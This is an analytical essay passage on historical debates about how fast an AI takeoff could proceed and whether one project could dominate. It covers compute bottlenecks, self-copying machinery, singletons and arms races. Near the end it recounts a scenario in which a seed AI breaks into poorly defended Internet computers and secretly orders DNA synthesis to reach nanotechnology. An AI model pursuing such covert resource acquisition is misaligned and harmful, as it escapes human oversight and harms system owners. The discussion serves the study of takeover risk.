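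Even 1.25 may be too high for a program on fixed hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers estimated r over years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the progress they credited to better software may have come from more hardware. The transformer, the neural-net design behind today's language models, for example, brings much larger gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power. But AI researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments, or think of improvements that need no experiments.

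How far thinking can replace computing power matters more than the exact value of r. Suppose AI research needs both thinking and large experiments, and beyond some point extra thinking can't make up for a lack of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that fixed hardware then limits useful research effort, however many brilliant AIs are thinking. A software explosion would then be possible only if it would also have happened with a constant number of human researchers, which the paper considers fairly implausible. If thinking can replace experiments easily enough, an explosion looks at least possible.

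*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds the tasks that only people can do. In its model, research capacity grows as computing becomes more effective and as machines take over more of those tasks, and the slower of these two processes determines the long-run growth rate. Growth explodes only if that slower process is fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

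## How fast a superintelligence could change the physical world and the economy

A superintelligence with a perfect design for a power station would still need somebody to build the station, but most of the growth equations treat progress as a product of thinking. Max More doubted that human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence, and he found it even harder to believe that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks.

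### More's surge

More was willing to suppose that a leap well beyond human intelligence might come suddenly within a few decades. He still expected the world to change gradually, because a superintelligence would have to work within an economy of people, companies and other machines. He looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself, but didn't think he could then change the world alone. He would need plenty of money and other people's cooperation, and would mostly have to move at the pace of the slower organisations that dominated the economy. He thought computer scientists were readier than economists to believe that superintelligence would suddenly make all the old rules obsolete.

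Experiments also take time. Suppose a medicine takes ten years to develop, with two years spent thinking and eight spent making it and testing it on patients. An AI that does all the thinking instantly saves only two years. This is a strong argument against rapid change from Vinge's weak superhumanity, which only thinks faster. It is a weaker argument against rapid change from a mind that thinks better, because such a mind might start with a medicine that works, where people would have tried nine others first. Skipping those failed experiments can save far more time than thinking faster between them.

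Max More thought the effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He expected that one or a few would not speed up the whole economy much. If superintelligence came from closer integration of people and machines, which he considered most likely, it could spread quickly and change would be faster. But he didn't explain why an artificial superintelligence would stay rare. People can copy software, so the number of copies would depend mostly on how much hardware each one needed.

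More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity," and his best evidence was the history of computers in business. Companies had used computers widely for decades, but productivity gains had become apparent only in the few years before he wrote, as companies reorganised their work around the machines. He was right about the timing, since American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade. Much of the delay came from people, who had to work out new procedures and then persuade each other to adopt them. A superintelligence might work out the procedures in an afternoon, but persuading people to adopt them could still take years.

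Hanson also argued in his comment on Vinge that faster or smarter calculation lowers the cost of certain kinds of production once, so world output jumps once and then grows at its old rate. If better calculation cut all production costs by a tenth, the same resources would produce about 11 per cent more, which is roughly three years' growth at the 3.4 per cent annual rate in Hanson's investment model. To raise the growth rate, a superintelligence would have to keep finding savings of this size. Whether it could do so depends partly on whether improvements get harder to find.

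### Benford's resistive term

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". Equations in physics often give infinite answers because they leave out friction or electrical resistance. In the simplest equations, a swing pushed in time with its motion goes higher and higher without limit, but friction limits how high a real swing goes. Benford meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt anyone who tried to race ahead.

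In Finney's equation for a singularity, dx/dt = x², the outcome depends heavily on the strength and form of any resistance. Without resistance, x starts at 1 and reaches infinity at t = 1. If resistance subtracts 0.5x from the growth rate, x still reaches infinity, at about t = 1.4. If it subtracts 0.001x³ instead, x can never exceed 1,000, but it reaches 500 at almost exactly t = 1. So Benford was right that some resistive term will always remove the infinity, but a weak one still allows a very large, fast change. Benford gave no estimate of how strong the resistance would be.

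Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said he had never claimed otherwise. He thought it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took, since some barriers people regard as immutable might turn out to be misconceptions.

Benford and Vinge disagreed about whether the minority who moved ahead would still need everyone else. Benford expected that most of humanity would stay behind, and that the minority would have to protect what it needed from their envy and could get physical power only by dealing with them. He also thought the majority would barely notice that anyone had moved ahead, which is hard to reconcile with their being outraged about it. Vinge answered that such beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people they had left behind.

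Vinge gave Benford no reason for "soon", but he came closer to giving one in his reply to another commentator, Anders Sandberg, who had pointed out that even advanced manufacturing needs time for reconfiguration, development and testing. Vinge expected the next thirty years to bring "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had spent enormous sums on the old kind. This describes much software fairly well, since software can reach millions of users within weeks, but a superintelligence would also need power stations and chip factories, which still take years to build.

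### Finney's "social shear"

On 7 September 1998 Hal Finney suggested that economic growth might be the wrong way to measure the coming changes. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, because people are naturally conservative and already own a lot of working equipment. Some people would push forward as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. Finney called this "social shear", after the strain in a material when forces push its layers in opposite directions, and added that such strain often ends in catastrophe.

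Hanson replied that evening that growth had been like this for a long time. He said people had always had many more ideas than they could put into practice, and that growth had long been limited partly by how fast they could absorb changes. If so, a superintelligence that only produced more unused ideas would change little. But it might also think of ideas that are easier to adopt, or do some of the work of putting them into practice, and past inventors' difficulties are a poor guide to how much that would help.

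Finney's doubt about the measure also matters, because people could agree on what would happen and still disagree about whether it was explosive. Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities while an economist saw only a modest rise in national output. On 17 September, Hanson defined explosive growth as sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy, and Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know or care about that. A takeoff that Yudkowsky considered hard could therefore be barely visible by Hanson's measure, at least for a while.

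Hanson also expected the economy to change. By 1 October he had built a simple growth model in which machines replace workers instead of helping them. According to the summary that Yudkowsky quoted back to him, steady growth could easily become ten or more times as fast, while wages might fall as quickly as computer prices. Ten times 3.4 per cent is 34 per cent a year, which would double the economy in less than two and a half years. This would be a bigger surge than More seems to have had in mind and would not require new ways of making things, but remaking the world would still take years.

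### Yudkowsky's appeal to Drexler

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would remove nearly all of these delays. In *Professional intuitions*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that a seed AI could probably become intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology, which could turn the planet into a computer. He counted this as explosive growth. Hanson had objected that this claim was about eventual consequences, not rates. Yudkowsky asked why anyone with the will and the technology would "go slowly just to obey some equation derived from agriculture".

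Hanson replied that economists knew about far more than agriculture, and that Yudkowsky had to say how fast the opportunities would arrive and how fast anyone would take advantage of them.

Drexler had a better answer to this than Yudkowsky gave. In *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book Yudkowsky was referring to, Drexler imagined a molecular machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they hadn't run out of chemicals long before. The argument depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. A kilogram of self-copying machinery needs 40 doublings to become about a billion tonnes, which takes less than two days if each doubling takes an hour, a little over three years if each takes a month, and 40 years if each takes a year.

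Any estimate of how fast a superintelligence could change the physical world is only as reliable as the doubling time it assumes for self-copying machines. Bacteria can copy themselves in well under an hour, so molecular machinery can work that fast, but they make more bacteria, not computers or power stations. Nobody had built a machine that could make nearly anything molecule by molecule, including itself, by 1998, and nobody has since. Even a working one would need energy, raw materials and a way to get rid of its waste heat.

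Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had no intuition about whether Drexler was right, but that Drexler didn't sound like a crank and had said nothing Yudkowsky knew to be false, so he had "no choice" but to trust Drexler's conclusions. Hanson had already warned him that asking Drexler had obvious problems with bias and that it was better to evaluate Drexler's arguments. Yudkowsky also held that only people who understood a technology could argue about it, so he believed in nanotechnology but didn't argue about it. This was honest, but it meant that he declined to debate a subject on which a large part of his case for speed depended.

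Sullivan, who hadn't read Drexler's work, sided with Hanson and reported that most chemists he knew laughed at it. He was neutral himself, since Drexler might have some nice equations but the chemists had experience of real reactions. Another subscriber, Hara Ra, who joined the thread between Yudkowsky and Hanson the next day, answered that the chemists were right that ordinary reaction chemistry would certainly never build such a machine, but that this didn't matter. Dan Clemmensen had read *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book, and had looked for a refutation. Two days into Yudkowsky's exchange with Hanson, he told the list that he had asked several newsgroups and a meeting of nanotechnology enthusiasts in Palo Alto, and that nobody could point him to a quantitative criticism or a specific flaw.

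Clemmensen's search is better evidence than the laughter. But experts seldom write careful refutations of machines that nobody is close to building, so their silence is weak evidence about whether such a machine would work, and even weaker evidence about how long the first one would take to develop.

Yudkowsky also argued that nobody should expect a precedent for the change he had in mind, because sudden, extreme events such as supernovas are common in the universe but destroy any life close enough to see them. He compared sceptics to people on a planet falling into the Sun who have seen ice melt and water evaporate but see no reason to think that the whole planet will vaporise. Hanson answered that a simulation of the planet's motion, based on well-understood physics, would persuade everybody, and so would a record of rising temperatures. Sullivan answered that supernovas and computer crashes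 only destroy things, whereas the singularity was supposed to be a sudden increase in complexity, for which he found few plausible precedents. Hanson's reply is the more damaging because a reliable model would make up for the lack of precedents, and no one had a model of an AI building its own factories.

### Bostrom's four cases

Nick Bostrom took both technologies seriously and considered what each would do without the other. He discussed every combination except having neither, which was the situation in 1998.

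| | Without nanotechnology | With nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Without superintelligence | Progress at the usual pace | Very fast progress, but several years before people make most things this way |
| With superintelligence | Important features of the world might change radically in a very short time | The whole Earth might become a giant computer in a few days |

Only nanotechnology and superintelligence together would remake the planet in days. Nanotechnology alone would be slower because somebody would have to design everything it makes, and Bostrom thought the design problems for complex machines and medical instruments would be huge. Vinge agreed, and expected progress to level off in that case as the tools and design problems became too complex for people. Bostrom thought superintelligence alone might change some important things that quickly, especially thought and experience.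 Those could change inside computers while roads and factories stayed much the same.

In his objection, More wrote that physical changes would take time unless "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" appeared before the superintelligence. He and Bostrom therefore disagreed more about a superintelligence that still has to develop nanotechnology than about one that already has it.

Bostrom believed a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. But it would have to build the first molecular machines with the tools people already had, and then test them. The delays More described would all apply at this stage, while the superintelligence still depended on human laboratories, suppliers and money. A sufficiently good designer might need only a few attempts or might need thousands, and nobody on the list had a way to estimate how many.

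In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI's computing power would rise sharply only when it became intelligent enough to advance technology, for instance by improving circuits, aiding molecular manufacturing or solving the protein folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, provided a partial test in 2020 when it predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Biologists soon used it widely, but no molecular factories followed. Solving an important intellectual problem had left most of the engineering undone. This is weak evidence about a mind that could also work on the next step, because AlphaFold does one narrow job.

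If nanotechnology proves impossible, or takes decades even for a superintelligence, the fast scenarios need another way to build things. Robots that build robots in ordinary factories could start from existing industry rather than from a kilogram of machinery. If they doubled that industry every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years. That growth would be astonishing, but people would still have years to notice and respond.

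### Software as a test of the objection

More's objection should be weakest for software, which is one of the easiest things to speed up because it needs no factory and a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. But even if AI wrote most of the code, people would still have to decide which programs were worth making, check them and release them, and other people would have to want them.

Suppose AI lets programmers write three times as much code, but they release only one and a half times as many programs. This gap would fit More's objection, but it could have other causes. Programmers might use AI mainly for small changes that would never have become a release, or users might already have most of the programs they want. In either case, the gap would exist because the extra code was worth less, not because people were slow to absorb it.

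A gap of this kind would be weaker evidence about a much more capable system. Such a system might do the checking and releasing itself, which would close much of the gap between coding and releases. It could not so easily give people more time to try new programs, so More's objection probably holds for a superintelligence that has to sell things to people. But a seed AI that rewrites its own code uses the improvements itself, so downloads don't limit it. It would face the delays More described only when it needed something from outside, such as more computers, and only until it had the infrastructure of its own that Vinge expected.

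## Whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else

An AI that has to buy computers and wait for factories gives other projects time to catch up. If they catch up, many groups will have powerful AIs even after a very fast takeoff. Otherwise, whoever runs the first one may end up controlling everything. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, devoted most of his comment on Vinge to this problem. He thought a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead in every field.

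### Sandberg on how technology spreads

Sandberg took the opposite view seriously. A group with a useful technology that few others have is more likely to get the next one early, so if technology builds on itself faster than knowledge spreads, the gaps between groups will grow exponentially. He pointed out that many poor countries were doing reasonably well but seemed almost static compared with the West, and that some of their scientists couldn't afford the important journals in their own fields.

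Sandberg countered that trade, publication and imitation help others catch up. Unlike a machine, know-how stays with the seller after a sale, so selling it spreads it. Comparative advantage gives leaders a reason to trade even with people who are worse at everything, since both sides gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best. Scientists publish their results, and latecomers who read them can skip the expensive experiments. Sandberg's example of a fast spread was the mobile phone. Swedes nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost only the rich had one, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population owned one and it was no longer a status symbol.

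His graph showed successive technologies spreading through society faster and faster, but he added that the speed of spread has to be compared with how often new technologies appear. If a product takes five years to reach everybody and its successor arrives after ten, latecomers have the same technology as the leaders half the time. If a successor arrives every year, latecomers are always about five products behind, even though each product still takes five years to spread.

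Sandberg also argued that as knowledge grows, each person can master a smaller part of it, so a development project needs specialists from more fields. A small group will therefore lack the know-how to lead in every field, and if it hires the missing specialists, it will no longer be small. Sandberg thought one of the most interesting questions was how large a group must be to keep developing indefinitely. He guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

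This is persuasive when the specialists are human. The most advanced computer chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company, and no country makes such chips by itself. An AI program, however, could learn a speciality once and then run on as many machines as its owner has, so one project with enough hardware might supply its own chemists, lawyers and chip designers. It would still need mines and factories, so the size of Sandberg's smallest group would depend much more on machinery than on people.

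### Four conditions for a dominant technology

Some people on the list imagined what Sandberg called a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everybody else. The usual candidates were superintelligent AI, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. Sandberg argued that such a technology has to meet four conditions:

1. No other technology can stop it in practice, and neither can simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
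2. Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a similar or competing technology.
3. Its owner can detect attempts to develop one.
4. Its owner is clearly willing to use it to gain dominance, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons failed this test. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it could not control their development worldwide. Spies inside the American programme had helped the Soviet one. The nuclear powers later discouraged other countries from building bombs, but this gave none of them power over all the rest. Sandberg expected much the same of superintelligence, because it would be developed amid plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes.

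The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a superintelligence, unlike a stock of bombs, might design better versions of itself and keep watch on foreign laboratories, which would help its owner detect rivals and stop them. The list is still useful because it shows how much a project would need besides getting there first. For example, a project could be a year ahead and have no idea what a rival in another country was doing.

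### Nielsen's Dominant and Limited AI

Michael Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would want to dominate people. He called an AI Dominant if it seized control of every area where people consider their own dominance important. In a Limited AI scenario, it would take over some niche that people hardly occupy and leave much of human life as it was. One of his examples was the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for President. A better one, which he admitted was rather extreme, was bacteria. People and bacteria can both reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and their interests mostly differ.

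Vinge found the analogy especially interesting and agreed that nobody dominates bacteria. He thought people and superhumans might share the same territory, and that people might take a superhuman for a force of nature rather than an intelligence. The superhumans might also prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. Unfortunately, he added, "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck where people live.

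Bacteria are a favourable example because they are tiny and people depend on them for fertile soil. Large animals that competed with people for land have done much worse. Billions of people who use farmland, metal and electricity seem more like the large animals, at least if the AI's goals include building things on Earth.

Nielsen's distinction is also independent of Sandberg's. One project could pull far ahead with an AI that has little interest in human affairs, or many AIs, with none far ahead of the others, could push people out of everything they care about running.

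### Firms and markets as superintelligences

With his replies to the commentators, Vinge included a 1996 essay about kinds of competition in which the losers' knowledge survives. Very different types of bacteria pass genes to one another, so a solution that is useless today remains available somewhere for later. Corporations compete mainly through knowledge, and when one fails, its people usually take their ideas elsewhere. Vinge suggested that posthuman minds might live like this, merging to work on a very complex problem and then splitting into smaller minds. In such a world, it would be hard to separate one project from another.

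Damien Sullivan was struck by the part about corporations. On 13 September, in a post that Hanson later chose for the selection by Finney and colleagues, he argued that much of what the list was waiting for had already happened. He pictured the market as an ocean of human minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. He described how a huge organisation had formed out of it to send people to the Moon, then dissolved when nobody could sustain the effort. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. In his view, a chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions that rest on far more processing than one person could do. He called firms "self-modifying" and counted them as superintelligences. He thought direct links between brains would be revolutionary for individuals, but above the human level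 they would mostly make the existing process more efficient.

If he was right, new minds would join a process already under way, and its history is fairly reassuring. Companies have been reorganising themselves for centuries without any of them pulling far ahead of the rest of the world economy.

But software that rewrites itself could do several things that a firm can't. A firm can replace its staff, but it can't redesign their brains. It also can't copy its best engineer and has to find another, who took more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a software project with enough hardware could run a thousand copies of its program the same day. A reorganisation may take a year, and managers often can't tell whether it helped, because they have no copy of the old company to compare with the new one. A program could save its current version, test a change overnight on a set of problems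 and go back if the results were worse. Because these differences make firms much slower to modify themselves, their record is weak evidence about how far a self-rewriting program could get ahead.

Leading firms can also lose their lead when engineers change jobs and take ideas with them. A project that relied on a program instead of engineers wouldn't have this problem, but a thief who copied the program's files would get all of it at once, which nobody can do with a company. Easy copying could therefore lengthen a lead or wipe it out, depending on how well the owner guards the files.

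Sullivan's post also raises a problem for Sandberg's argument. Sullivan thought Western companies could make things that other countries couldn't, even when those countries knew how, because they lacked mass literacy, reliable contracts and secure property. Publishing research spreads knowledge but not the other things needed to use it. For AI, one of these is computing power, without which a rival can't train a large model even after reading every paper.

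### Bostrom's singleton and Yudkowsky's closed loop

Nick Bostrom expected this competition to end. On 8 September, he reminded the list that he had defined a "singleton" as "a power which does not face any external competition", constrained only by physical nature and standards it had set for itself. His singleton thesis was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future".

Bostrom (1998) told the list in November that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He thought the concept had more to do with global efficiency than with being one mind, since a singleton could contain many independent minds. Hanson had described a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up resources that everyone could have shared, and a singleton would prevent such waste. The hypothesis didn't specify what goal the singleton would pursue efficiently. One possible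 goal was to let humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion.

McCluskey (1998), another of Vinge's thirteen commentators, replied that this should be called "noncoercive world government", and that if the phrase sounded odd, it was probably because it would be hard to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires. Bostrom answered that people can be free from coercion without having all their desires satisfied. For example, if people lived as uploads, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or steal from one another.

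In this form the thesis was about history's eventual outcome, which a treaty or a slow merger of states could bring about as well as an AI could. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) made the connection with technological leads explicit, writing that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to prevent others from catching up. This is almost exactly Sandberg's second condition. But he also described routes that need no such lead, such as a moral code whose followers favour one another until everybody finds it worthwhile to join. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

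Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a decisive lead. His comment on Vinge divides the singularity into two stages. In "Horizon", better technology produces smarter minds, which produce better technology. This loop runs through society as a whole and can last a generation. In "Transcend", the same loop runs inside a seed AI, and he wrote that the entire process could take a fraction of a second. The trade, publication and imitation that Sandberg described have time to work during Horizon, but would not during a Transcend that fast.

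Yudkowsky did not think the list's members were well placed to be first. One of them, den Otter (1998), proposed in *Singularity mailing list* that transhumanists watch the relevant technologies, acquire wealth and set up their own research facility for superintelligence. He believed they had a huge edge, partly because they had so much technical talent. Yudkowsky replied, "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power." He suggested that the nanotechnology company Zyvex might have an edge, or the laboratories at MIT, or, if one was being really generous, Yudkowsky himself. He thought that if all the Extropians worked together, they would simply slow things down.

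Yudkowsky and Sandberg disagreed about how many fields a project has to lead in. Yudkowsky thought one was enough, because the AI would take care of the others. (Even so, he wanted a Manhattan Project to help with his five-year plan, and the original employed more than 100,000 people.) On this view, Sandberg's competing groups and early prototypes would do little to stop one project from pulling far ahead. Ten projects might all be stuck at the same bottleneck with very similar programs, and the first to get past it would leave the other nine behind.

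However, if the ten programs are that similar, the idea that gets one of them unstuck will probably work for the rest, and somebody else may be close to finding it. The outcome then depends on whether the leader's jump is over before the others get unstuck too. Yudkowsky forecast that the singularity would follow a working AI by anywhere from an hour to a year. That range allows either outcome, since nobody could react within an hour but several of the other nine probably could within a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to this dispute in 2008, when they debated whether growth would be local or global.

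### A hard takeoff during an arms race

In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge agreed that wars and other disasters would probably do little to slow technical progress. He told the story of two states racing to be first with a superhuman mind to illustrate one of the few really deadly exceptions.

The two states spy on each other, which spreads knowledge and keeps either side from getting far ahead, as Sandberg would expect, but it also means the race is decided in its last hours. A project with a two-day lead can't spend a year testing its system before switching it on, as a project with a two-year lead could. A government that believes it is about to lose permanently also has a reason to attack first, which is the desperate counterattack in Sandberg's fourth condition. If knowledge spreads as easily as he thought, one project is less likely to dominate, but a race between states that believe one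 project could dominate may be more dangerous.

By 2005 Bostrom listed preventing arms races as one advantage of a singleton. He warned that trying to create one by force while others still had significant power would carry its own risks.

### Leads between AI companies

The record of AI companies so far looks more like Sandberg's picture than Yudkowsky's. OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 and published almost nothing about its design. About a year later, Anthropic and Google had models that were roughly as good. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4, Meta released a comparable model, Llama 3.1, that anyone could download and run. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and again did not explain how it had done so. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could also download and which came close to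 o1 in mathematics and programming.

Rivals caught up even when the leader kept its methods secret, probably because they worked from the same earlier research and could see from the leader's product that it could be built. These dates compare released products, though. A company may have something considerably better that it hasn't released, and outsiders can't easily measure that lead.

A lead of a few months also means very different things at different rates of growth. Suppose two projects follow exactly the same path, six months apart:

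| Time it takes a project to double its ability | Advantage of the project that is six months ahead |
|---|---|
| Two years | 1.2 times |
| One year | 1.4 times |
| One month | 64 times |
| One week | about 67 million times |

In every row, the follower is as good at its work as the leader and is never more than six months behind. If a feedback loop became strong enough to shorten the doubling time from a year to a month, a wide gap would open between two projects that had looked level for years. The leader would probably never reach the last row, because it would run short of hardware or easy improvements long before then, and the follower would reach the same limit six months later. But during those six months the leader might be able to do what Bostrom described and stop anyone else from catching up.

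AI projects held only short leads from 2023 to 2025, but their models mostly did not redesign themselves, so a project whose AI did might still pull far ahead. A follower also might not stay six months behind. With a capable AI of its own, it might copy the leader's advances in days, or steal the files, but a leader that stopped selling access to its system would be harder to imitate. Sandberg noted in 1998 that ways of amplifying intelligence would strongly increase the rate of growth but could also make knowledge spread much faster. He didn't think it was obvious whether they would widen or narrow the gaps between groups.

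## Objections raised on the SL4 list in 2000 and 2001

In September 1998 Hanson had asked why anyone should expect an explosion. Most of those who argued with Yudkowsky in 2000 and 2001 already expected some kind of singularity, but they disagreed with him about how to build the first AI, what hardware it would need and whether a fast takeoff could be safe. Members carried these arguments between SL4 and Extropians. For example, Ben Goertzel explained his plans on SL4, while a six-day exchange about speed in May 2001 was on Extropians.

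### A couple of weeks

In 1998 Yudkowsky had allowed anything from an hour to a year between a working AI and the singularity. By 16 August 2001 he had narrowed that forecast. He told the Extropians list that once somebody had a human-equivalent AI, its intelligence would probably "go vertical" after a couple of weeks. He thought better software and more hardware would easily carry it to superintelligence and nanotechnology.

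Yudkowsky was correcting Charles Hixson, a subscriber who had put real dates into "Staring Into the Singularity". Hixson assumed that computer speed was doubling every eighteen months in March 2001 and that each doubling would take half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to 36 months, so computer speed would become infinite in March 2004. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was a metaphor, and that even in the metaphor the speedup began only when AIs were doing the research. Hixson replied that computers already took part in nearly every phase of chip design, so the feedback had started years earlier and was slow because it had to pass through human engineers. Sullivan had made much the same point in 1998. Hixson had little trust in his own date, since he remembered another trend curve that had projected infinite electricity by about 1984.

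Hixson also recalled that *Creating Friendly AI*, the Singularity Institute's long 2001 text on making an AI safe, gave 32 processors running at 2 GHz as the minimum hardware for a seed AI. Yudkowsky said he had made up the number as an example, and that it described an AI still under development. He thought any profitable business could already afford enough hardware to start, and probably could have in 1995, if its staff had known what they were doing.

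Yudkowsky's forecast of a couple of weeks depends on good software being the only thing missing. If it is, plenty of computers will already be able to run the software when someone finds it, and the AI won't have to wait for anything. Goertzel doubted that the software would develop in the order Yudkowsky expected, and other critics doubted that the computers would be of much use.

### Goertzel's order of work

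Goertzel had spent years programming Webmind, and he was at least as optimistic as Yudkowsky about how soon AI would arrive. On 30 April 2001, Goertzel estimated on Extropians that 15 to 30 people could turn his existing program into "a real AI" in one to three years. That is 15 to 90 person-years, far less than the Manhattan Project Yudkowsky had wanted in 1998.

Goertzel was more cautious about when such an AI would start to improve itself. Four days earlier, the SL4 member Patrick McCuller had answered a message in which Goertzel described "a fairly concrete path to the Singularity". Goertzel had the impression that Yudkowsky wanted self-modification early, perhaps in the first stage, as the best way to get a fairly intelligent AI. He wasn't completely sure this was wrong, but after a lot of thought he hadn't seen a good way to do it. On his own path, the AI would be fairly intelligent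 before it began rewriting itself.

Goertzel wanted two things that didn't exist yet. One was a formal database of knowledge about algorithms, programming languages and AI, which a young AI could learn from more easily than from journal articles. His model was Mizar, a project that had translated a good deal of university mathematics into a language computers can check. The other was a programming language that was fast enough for a large AI and had a precise mathematical definition, so that the AI could reason about what a change to its own code would do. C was fast, but it let programs refer directly to locations in memory, which Goertzel thought made such reasoning much harder.

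McCuller liked the idea of the database but pointed out that after 28 years of work, Mizar's staff had 20,000 theorems, about two a day, and still had much left to do. He added that Mizar's language wasn't sophisticated enough for computer science and that nobody was funding the project on a large scale. Goertzel's path therefore had the same difficulty as Lenat's Cyc. An AI that could read ordinary textbooks wouldn't need the database, but it would already have to be quite intelligent.

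Goertzel also doubted that a young AI could learn enough from its own code. Aleks Jakulin, a subscriber to Extropians, had suggested that a seed AI didn't need good eyesight or hearing, and could operate in a simple world of disk space, processor time and network connections while it concentrated on rewriting itself. Goertzel replied that the AI system alone wasn't a rich enough environment, but that fortunately there was the Internet. If he was right, the AI's progress would depend partly on how fast it could learn about things outside itself. Max More had made a similar point about superfast minds. But an AI can read web pages much faster than it can run experiments, so the delay might be short.

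Goertzel's version of the objection that a young AI needs a long education was weaker than it might seem. On 1 October 2000 he sent SL4 an excerpt from his forthcoming book *Creating Internet Intelligence*, in which he imagined a society of many Webminds. Two of them could produce a fully formed Webmind, ready for work. They might instead make a "baby" with a partly empty mind, which would need a teacher, because it could turn out much smarter than its parents. He didn't say how long the teaching would take, but the teachers were other Webminds, so the lessons might run at machine speed.

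In the excerpt, Goertzel wrote that no existing program was close to being able to rewrite its own code, but that Webminds might be able to do it "in a decade or so", which would be around 2010. If he still believed this when he forecast a real AI for 2002 to 2004, he expected that AI to exist for six years or more before it could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky would have expected the whole takeoff to happen within the AI's first month.

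They still agreed on the likely outcome. In July, Goertzel (2001) wrote in *Singularity vs. Ronald Mcdonald* that creating an intelligence beyond the human level was the most likely path to a singularity and would very likely lead to one. He objected only to treating this as certain, and so to making it part of the definition. He thought people might conceivably learn to reshape the solar system without ever creating a superhuman mind, but he found that immensely unlikely.

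### Whether the Internet had enough computing power

The May exchange on Extropians began on the 24th, when Anne Marie Tobias compared humanity during the singularity to an object that a black hole pulls into strings. In her account, scientists would enhance themselves first, then businessmen, and Tibetan goat herders last. Forty-one minutes later, Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that he expected the world's last hunter-gatherers to become transhuman on the same day he did. He added that "a significant faction" thought the idea of a slow singularity was silly.

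Spike Jones, another subscriber, asked whether a seed AI built that year would have enough computers for a fast singularity. Yudkowsky answered the next day that the Internet already had enough computing power, much of it "poorly defended", so an AI could break in and use it. He added that laboratories would make DNA to order and turn it into protein. An AI that could work out how proteins fold might then get Drexler's nanotechnology in three or four days using a courier service, or in one or two if it could spend millions of dollars unnoticed. He called this slightly but not extremely optimistic. If the hardware turned out to be insufficient, he thought the AI would "hum around" without much effect on society rather than cause a slow singularity.

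Robert Bradbury estimated that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that the Internet had about 10¹⁰ machines performing 10⁹ each. An AI would need to capture one machine in a thousand to match a single brain, and he doubted that it could, because most machines were behind firewalls. His count of machines was very generous, at more than one for every person on Earth. With half a billion machines, the AI would need one in fifty. If it needed a hundred times the power of a brain, as Yudkowsky had once allowed, even capturing all half a billion would not be enough.

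Bradbury thought an AI with one brain's worth of computing would improve only slowly. He argued that people have that much and don't know how to redesign themselves, and that the AI would have no spare capacity to make copies of itself, change them and discard the failures. This objection is strong against an AI that improves by evolution, but weaker against Yudkowsky's seed AI, which was supposed to redesign one module at a time. Testing a module takes much less hardware than running a second mind, although testing a new overall architecture would probably require running something close to a whole copy.

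The most technical objection came from James Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*. He was baffled that so many knowledgeable people treated the Internet as one enormous computer. He argued that its links were slow and that most programs have parts that must constantly exchange results, so spreading them over the Internet would usually make them slower. He thought this applied to essentially every plausible AI design. An AI on a local cluster of machines was feasible, in his view, but it would not be able to take over the Internet, at least for the next several years.

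Yudkowsky replied that a mature seed AI would adapt itself to whatever hardware it had. He argued that people see in three dimensions without effort, though the task would sound impossibly hard to anyone who had to program it by hand. An AI native to computers might find distributed programming just as easy. He agreed that nobody should start developing an AI on the Internet.

Rogers said this missed the point. As people add machines to a distributed system, its performance rises to a peak and then falls, and the peak comes earlier on a slow network. He asked Yudkowsky to explain how an AI could get around mathematical limits "without invoking magic".

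A simple case shows what Rogers meant. Suppose one machine needs 10,000 seconds for a job, several machines can divide it equally, and coordination adds one second per machine on a slow network or a hundredth of a second on a fast one:

| Machines | Time on the slow network | Time on the fast network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 seconds | 10,000 seconds |
| 100 | 200 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,010 seconds | 20 seconds |
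| 10,000 | 10,001 seconds | 101 seconds |

On the slow network, 10,000 machines are no better than one for a job that needs so much coordination, and no amount of intelligence changes this.

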